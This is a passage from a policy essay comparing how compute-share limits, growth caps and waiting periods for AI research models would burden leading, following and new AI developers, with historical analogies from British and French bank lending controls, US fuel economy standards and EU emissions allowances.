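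The rule is much harsher on a newcomer with nothing to sell. A start-up that rents chips only to train its model uses nearly all its compute for capabilities. To do a $490 million training run, it would need to spend about $3.3 billion on compute in total, with the other 85% going to customers or safety work, or sitting idle. Regulators could exempt companies far from the frontier, but they would again have to decide where to draw the line. A start-up that was using 90% of its compute for capabilities when it crossed that line would have to cut its capabilities compute to a sixth of its previous level.

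### Equal percentages and unequal burdens

The August proposal by Lifland and colleagues is stricter. It would require a company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. For each unit of compute a company spent on capabilities, it would therefore have to use at least 14 to serve customers. If idle chips don't count towards the total, a company without enough customers can't use its full 5%.

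Take three developers whose demand from customers stays as it is now:

| Units of compute | Leader | Fast follower | New entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 50 |
| For customers now | 500 | 100 | 2 |
| For capabilities now | 400 | 260 | 45 |
| For capabilities under a 15% cap | 150 | 60 | 7.5 |
| For capabilities under the August proposal | 36 | 7 | 0.1 |

The leader now has 1.5 times the follower's capabilities compute. Under the 15% cap it has 2.5 times as much, which is the ratio of their fleets, and under the August proposal it has five times as much, which is the ratio of their customers. The leader has about nine times the entrant's capabilities compute now, 20 times under the cap and 250 times under the August proposal.

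Lifland and colleagues write that a compute-based slowdown "would apply to all frontier companies equally". They are comparing it with a system in which assessors judge each company's risk, and a hostile government might pressure the assessors to punish a company it dislikes. They have a good case on that point, since one percentage for everyone leaves less room for favouritism. But the burden falls most heavily on developers that do a lot of research for the size of their business, which are usually the younger ones.

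Support for the idea fits this pattern. According to Leicht, Mark Zuckerberg helped popularize it by suggesting that Meta might move more compute from research to inference. Leicht adds that cynics might see this as easy for a company that is better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. Under a customer minimum, a follower with few customers could lower its prices until people used its spare chips, so some of the gain from the rule would go to the public.

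The safety requirement, by contrast, slightly favors followers over a leader. Lifland and colleagues would have companies devote about 5% of their compute to safety research at first. Companies would have to publish the results and nearly all the code, including any discovery that improves capabilities, with exceptions for code that reveals a model's design. Lifland and colleagues chose publication because a company has little reason to use this compute to develop secret methods if its competitors can read the results. A leader with valuable private methods has more to lose from publishing than a follower, which can read everyone else's work.

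Equal shares would also preserve differences between countries. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one. If both countries adopted the same share, the advantage in capabilities research would also be about nine to one. If only the United States adopted the 15% cap, and Chinese developers went on spending 64% of their compute on capabilities, the American advantage in that research would fall to about two to one. If the United States alone adopted the August proposal instead, China would lead by 1.4 to one.

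A share rule could also take effect only after a trigger. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes that governments first specify which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks. Incentives to move compute and talent into other work, such as running existing models and building new applications, would begin only if companies crossed those thresholds. Nobody would lose anything until then, and the leading companies would presumably cross them first.

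### Waiting periods

A waiting period restricts which AI systems may help with research but does not limit the number of chips. Amodei calls it a speed limit. By Leicht's definitions it is closer to an input limit, because it reduces the quality of automated labour, which Larsen and Dean count among the inputs to AI development.

The proposed waiting periods vary widely. Anthropic has committed to 14 days. Amodei proposes that the law start at perhaps 60 to 90 days and let an agency lengthen it. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested nine months. How much a leader loses depends on how much better its newest model is than the one it may use. The next table compares the leader's permitted research model with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, at 93 days behind. It assumes that the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 5.5 months, as in Mozilla's figures.

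| Waiting period | Task length, as a share of the newest model's | Position relative to the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 94% | 79 days ahead |
| 60 days | 78% | 33 days ahead |
| 90 days | 69% | 3 days ahead |
| Nine months | 32% | about six months behind |

A 14-day waiting period would hardly hurt a leader. With a 90-day wait, the leader's researchers would be working with AI about as good as the best models anyone can download. With a nine-month wait, a Chinese developer outside the rule could do its research with better AI than an American leader could, though the leader would still have far more chips. These estimates are based on public models, so a leader with a stronger unreleased model would lose more.

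A waiting period does the most harm to whichever leader has the AI that is best at research. If the rule covers only a developer's use of its own models, a newcomer that relies on other companies' models loses nothing. elifland and romeo distinguish such internal lags from uniform ones, which also cover use by outsiders. Under a nine-month internal lag, the leader could sell a new model immediately, and rivals could use it to improve their own AI for months before the leader could do the same. A uniform lag would prevent this, but someone would have to tell customers' AI research apart from their other work.

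The effect of a waiting period also depends on which models trigger it. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's wait as applying to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". Under a law with that wording, a follower could use each new model immediately until it overtook the leader. Amodei's proposed law refers to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", but doesn't specify whether that means greater than the developer's own last model or the industry's best. If it means the developer's own, a follower would have to wait at every step of catching up.

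Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would set the whole field back about two months in fully automating AI research and 3.5 to 5 months in automating nearly all white-collar work. A 14-day wait throughout would set it back about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are very uncertain, and the longer one generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Postponing one pre-training run by six weeks, as Anthropic has done, adds only two or three days of delay, because the rest of the company's research continues. Häggström finds the 14-day offer almost too inadequate for words. Even if six more generations of Claude lay between the start of runaway self-improvement and the capabilities Häggström fears, six waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

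Lifland and colleagues find that a nine-month wait slows progress less than the compute shares they study while AI is still weak, and more once it is strong. The wait also has a larger effect if AI greatly speeds up its own development, so a company that doubts this has less reason to oppose the rule. Under a growth cap, the wait would set a leader back less. If the cap stretched the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can handle to 16.5 months, a nine-month-old model could handle tasks 69% as long as the newest model could, instead of 32%.

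## What percentage limits did to market shares in other industries

Evidence on how growth caps affect market shares has to come from other industries, and banking is the closest case. At various times from the 1960s to the 1980s, Britain and France used own-baseline caps, which limited each bank's growth to a percentage of its own past business.

Percentage limits on growth constrain market shares more in banking than they would in AI. If every bank's loans grow by 5%, each bank's share of lending stays the same. Training compute is only an input, so two AI developers whose compute grows at the same rate can still win or lose customers. A bank also needs a pound for every pound it lends, whereas an AI developer can use better methods to make up for missing compute.

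### British lending ceilings

In 1955 the London clearing banks, which ran the cheque system, and their associates in Scotland and Northern Ireland held over 85% of sterling commercial banking, according to Fforde in *Competition, innovation and regulation in British banking*. They operated as a cartel and set their interest rates by collective agreement. Merchant banks and foreign banks competed from outside the cartel, and they quadrupled their sterling business when the authorities suspended lending controls for three years from 1958.

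These banks were the fast followers of their day, and their growth brought them under the next limit. Their sterling deposits rose from under £1 billion at the end of 1958 to over £3 billion nine years later, according to the Bank of England's *Control of bank lending* (1968). In 1965 the authorities asked them, like the clearing banks, to restrict their lending. The Chancellor told Parliament that the limit for private-sector loans was 105% of the March 1965 level (Hansard, 1966). A bank that had been growing several times faster than its rivals could now increase these loans by only 5% from that level, the same as everyone else. By May 1966 the London clearing banks had used 4.5 of their five percentage points.

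In the spring of 1967 the limit was lifted for the clearing banks but not for the outside banks. The Bank of England could still restrain the clearing banks by making them leave "special deposits" with it, but it had no such arrangement for the others. For a while, only the banks outside the cartel had a ceiling, although nobody had designed the rule to protect the cartel. An AI regulator could accidentally favor leading developers in the same way if it lifted a growth cap for those that had passed safety audits while it still had no audit suited to smaller developers.

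Ceilings soon returned for the clearing banks. By the end of the decade, officials widely believed that the limits were preserving the industry's existing structure. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, lists "freezing the structure of the banking system" among the complaints, and reprints a memo that Fforde wrote at the Bank of England on 24 December 1970. Fforde argued that the ceilings reinforced the cartel because every potential outside competitor had its own limit. The clearing banks owned some of those competitors, and the ceilings kept a bank's subsidiary from growing enough to challenge its parent. Fforde was campaigning to abolish ceilings and gave no figures for individual banks' shares, so the memo is better evidence of how the rule worked than of how large its effect was.

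Business that the ceilings didn't cover kept growing. Lending to overseas residents, nearly all in foreign currency, rose from under £3 billion early in 1966 to about £14 billion at the end of 1970, when it made up over half of all advances by banks in Britain. The Bank of England's *The U.K. banking sector 1952-67* describes how the outside banks also lent heavily to local authorities and to one another. According to the Property Chronicle, the clearing banks lost market share during the 1960s to lightly supervised fringe lenders known as secondary banks. The ceilings could protect the clearing banks only from the competitors and kinds of lending that the ceilings covered. An own-baseline cap on training runs would have a similar gap if it left out experiments or foreign developers.

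The ceilings also reduced bank lending, rather than only moving loans around. Aikman, Bush and Taylor (2016), in *Monetary Versus Macroprudential Policies*, compared Britain's credit controls with changes in the central bank's interest rate and found that tighter controls reduced bank lending faster and more reliably than higher interest rates did.

Britain abolished both the ceilings and the cartel in 1971. Bank lending to the private sector was soon growing by 33% a year, and a secondary banking crisis followed in 1973–74. Because both ended at the same time, we can't attribute the burst of competition to the end of the ceilings alone.

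### The corset

The lending boom led the authorities to bring back a percentage limit in December 1973, this time on each bank's interest-bearing deposits. Bankers called it the corset. The Bank of England's *The supplementary special deposits scheme* gives the terms for the three periods in which it applied:

| Period | Baseline (average level) | Growth without penalty | Banks exempt below |
|---|---|---|---|
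| December 1973 to February 1975 | October–December 1973 | 8% in six months, then 1.5% a month | £3 million, later £5 million |
| November 1976 to August 1977 | August–October 1976 | 3% in six months, then 0.5% a month | £5 million |
| June 1978 to June 1980 | November 1977–April 1978 | 4% by August–October 1978, then 1% a month | £10 million |

A bank could exceed its limit, but it had to deposit part of the excess with the Bank of England without earning interest. From November 1974 the deposit was 5% of the first three percentage points of excess, 25% of the next two and 50% of anything beyond, so a bank in the top band had to raise two pounds for every extra pound it wanted to lend.

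After August 1977, banks expected the corset to return, and they seem to have inflated their baselines. The deposits it covered grew by 21% between July 1977 and June 1978, while the broad money supply grew by 14%. Banks appear to have issued certificates of deposit and used some of the money to buy bills from money-market dealers, which increased their deposits without new customers. An AI developer could raise its baseline in the same way, with a large training run that had no other use. The Bank of England responded by backdating the next baseline to November 1977–April 1978, but banks were already preparing by then. AI developers have had a similar warning, since Congress is already discussing limits on development inputs.

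The corset was hardest on banks that could have grown quickly, because they had the same percentage limit as every other bank, measured from what the Bank of England itself calls an arbitrary base. The authorities also calculated penalties for each bank separately. Small specialist banks complained about this because a large group could move business from a subsidiary that was over its limit to one that wasn't, and an independent bank couldn't.

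Exempting the smallest banks was partly a response to this, but it created another loophole. In the third period the exempt banks grew disproportionately fast, and some groups probably moved business into them. Splitting activity this way would be less useful under a cap on training runs, because ten small models are no substitute for one large one, whereas £100 million of deposits is worth the same when a group divides it among ten exempt banks.

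Banks kept much of the business that left their accounts. Instead of lending to a company, a bank could guarantee the company's bill, which was its promise to repay, and let an investor provide the money. Investors treated these guaranteed bills as nearly equivalent to bank deposits, but they didn't count toward the corset's limit. The amount held outside the banking system rose from £710 million in the third quarter of 1978 to nearly £2.7 billion in the second quarter of 1980, then fell below £500 million after the corset ended. Because the bank kept its customer, its business could grow while official figures showed no growth. The AI equivalent would be a developer that pays another company to generate its training data.

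Less lending moved abroad than officials had feared. After Britain abolished exchange controls in October 1979, residents could hold sterling deposits with foreign banks, where the corset didn't apply. These deposits rose only from about 1% to 2% of the domestic total. But the corset lasted only eight more months, and a permanent limit would have given customers more time to switch to foreign banks.

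Few banks paid penalties before 1980, so the corset was a mild restriction for much of the time it was in force. In March 1980 the government announced that the corset would end in June. Twenty-two banks had paid £104 million in deposits in February, and by July 47 banks were paying £456 million. The Bank of England thinks some of them accepted the penalty to keep or increase their market share in the last few months. Leading AI developers might do the same if the only penalty for breaking a growth cap were money.

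The banks as a group lost market share to building societies, the mutual savings institutions that provided most mortgages and weren't subject to the corset. Each group held about £17 billion of personal savings in 1973. By 1980 the banks had £30 billion and the building societies £42 billion. The corset was only one possible cause, because the societies also had tax advantages and many small savers. But the banks' mortgage lending then rose from £2.5 billion in May 1980 to £4.7 billion in November 1981, or 52% a year, which suggests that the corset did matter.

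The end of the corset also produced the kind of jump that critics of a compute cap predict. The deposits it had covered rose by about 14% in a single month. Some of that was old business returning to the banks' books, which officials had great difficulty telling apart from new growth. A regulator that lifted a compute cap would find it easier to identify new growth, because training runs that developers had not done would not be hidden in someone else's accounts.

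### French lending quotas

France used a stricter system for longer. From the end of 1972 until a reform in 1985, the *encadrement du crédit* limited each bank's outstanding loans to a permitted percentage change from a reference level. Sterdyniak and Vasseur (1985), in *Encadrement du crédit et politique monétaire*, conclude that setting lending quotas in proportion to each bank's starting position more or less fixed market shares and made the banking system passive.

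A bank that went over its quota had to hold extra reserves that earned no interest. If t is the excess in percent, the reserves as a percentage of all its restricted loans were

r = (0.3 + 0.15t) × t

When a bank exceeded its limit by 2%, r was 1.2%, so the bank had to set aside roughly 60% of the extra amount it had lent. At 5%, it had to set aside more than the whole excess. The penalty worked, and violations were rare and small.

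A bank that didn't need its full quota could also transfer the unused part to another bank for a fee, which reached 11% at the start of 1983. By the second half of 1984 the fee had fallen to zero, because demand for loans was weak and the quotas no longer restricted anyone. Sterdyniak and Vasseur object that these transfers paid the least dynamic banks for having been large in the past. The transfers also let a growing bank lend more than its past lending would have allowed, which the British ceilings did not.

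French banks sold lending capacity to competitors, which is some evidence against the worry that AI incumbents would never sell allowances to a newcomer. But the banks sold small amounts for limited periods, and an extra million francs was useful to a buyer by itself. An AI newcomer would need enough allowances for an entire frontier run.

From 1979, banks with less than 200 million francs of loans could grow four percentage points faster than the large banks. This allowed very little catching up. If large banks may grow 6% a year and a small one 10%, closing a tenfold gap takes 62 years, and the small bank would pass the 200 million franc threshold and lose the extra four points long before then. With the same four points added to a 58% cap on compute growth, closing a tenfold gap would take about 92 years.

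Exempt loans shifted market shares more than the bonus was likely to. The government wanted banks to finance exports, energy saving and some housing, so at first it left many such loans out of the quotas. These loans grew from 2% of bank credit to residents in 1973 to about 10% in 1982. Banks that specialised in them gained market share so quickly that the authorities raised the quotas of the banks that were losing share. Later the exempt loans got quotas of their own, so a bank's limits depended on the kind of loan as well as the bank's size. In 1984 large banks had to cut ordinary loans by 2.5%, but could increase loans for exports and investment by 12% and some housing loans by 26%. Exempting safety research from a compute cap could have a similar effect, because a developer that persuaded auditors to exempt more of its work could grow more than its rivals.

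Borrowers also turned to other sources of money. Bank loans financed from ordinary deposits fell from 57% of new domestic credit in 1970–72 to 36% in 1981–83, and bonds and lenders outside the quotas supplied much of the difference. Banks kept part of this business because they could exceed their quotas if they raised long-term money. Bonds grew from 3% to 13% of their funds. The exemption favoured banks that investors trusted enough to lend to long-term.

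### Equal percentages for carmakers

Neither country set a single maximum size for every bank, which would have been the banking equivalent of a shared growth cap. American fuel economy rules are closer to such a cap because they have long set one number for all carmakers. In 2002 each company's new cars had to average 27.5 miles per gallon and its light trucks 20.7, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

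In 1990 Senator Richard Bryan proposed a percentage increase instead. Each carmaker would have had to raise its own 1988 average fuel economy by 20% by 1995 and by 40% by 2001. A 40% improvement would take a carmaker that averages 25 miles per gallon to 35, and one that already averages 33 to 46. A common standard of 35 would require the same 40% improvement from the first carmaker but only 6% from the second.

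Each further gain is also likely to cost the efficient carmaker more, because it has already made the easy improvements. A National Academy of Sciences panel later wrote that equal percentage increases would punish "those who have done the most". Work Truck (2001) reported that a Toyota executive quoted this passage to the Senate. Toyota stood to benefit from the argument, but its interest doesn't affect the arithmetic.

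Bryan's rule set a minimum percentage improvement, whereas a cap on compute growth sets a maximum percentage increase. But a cap measured from each company's own baseline would, like Bryan's rule, penalise companies for restraint before the baseline year. A shared cap, like a common fuel standard, favours companies that are already efficient.

Congress never passed Bryan's bill, so its effect on market shares can't be observed. Even if it had passed, a company that met the standard could have sold as many cars as it liked, because fuel economy is an average per car. A cap on training compute directly limits how much compute a company can use for training.

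The existing rules show that the boundary between categories can matter a lot. Sport utility vehicles counted as light trucks, so a company could meet the weaker standard by selling them in place of large cars. In 2001 the House of Representatives voted 269 to 160 against a combined standard of 27.5 miles per gallon for cars and light trucks.

### Free emissions allowances

In the first three years of the European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, governments had to give away at least 95% of the allowances, and they mostly based each plant's share on its past emissions. Anyone could trade allowances, so a plant could buy more if it emitted more than its share, or sell any it didn't need.

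In a competitive market where companies can trade allowances, grandfathering affects who profits more than who produces. Suppose an allowance for one tonne of carbon dioxide costs €20, and a power station emits one tonne for each megawatt-hour of electricity. An established station that received the allowance free could sell it for €20, so it will generate electricity only if the price covers that €20 as well as its fuel. A new station that has to buy the allowance needs the same price. If the price of electricity rises by €20 per megawatt-hour, the new station breaks even on its allowance and the established one makes an extra €20. Without trading, as under the British ceilings, past activity determines how much each company may produce.

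Power companies in the European emissions trading system charged customers for much of the market value of allowances they had received free, and made windfall profits of billions of euros. From 2013, most of them had to buy their allowances.

Governments kept reserves of free allowances for newcomers, and from 2013 the EU-wide reserve was 5% of the total. But a "new entrant" was a new or expanded plant rather than a new company, so established firms could draw on the reserve too. In many countries, a plant that closed also lost its free allowances, which gave owners a reason to keep old plants running. If an AI reserve defined newcomers by data centre or model, the leading companies could also draw on it and would probably take much of it.

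A new power company without free allowances could still buy them from any of thousands of sellers, so no single rival could shut it out by refusing to sell. An AI newcomer that had to buy an allowance for a frontier run might find fewer than ten possible sellers.
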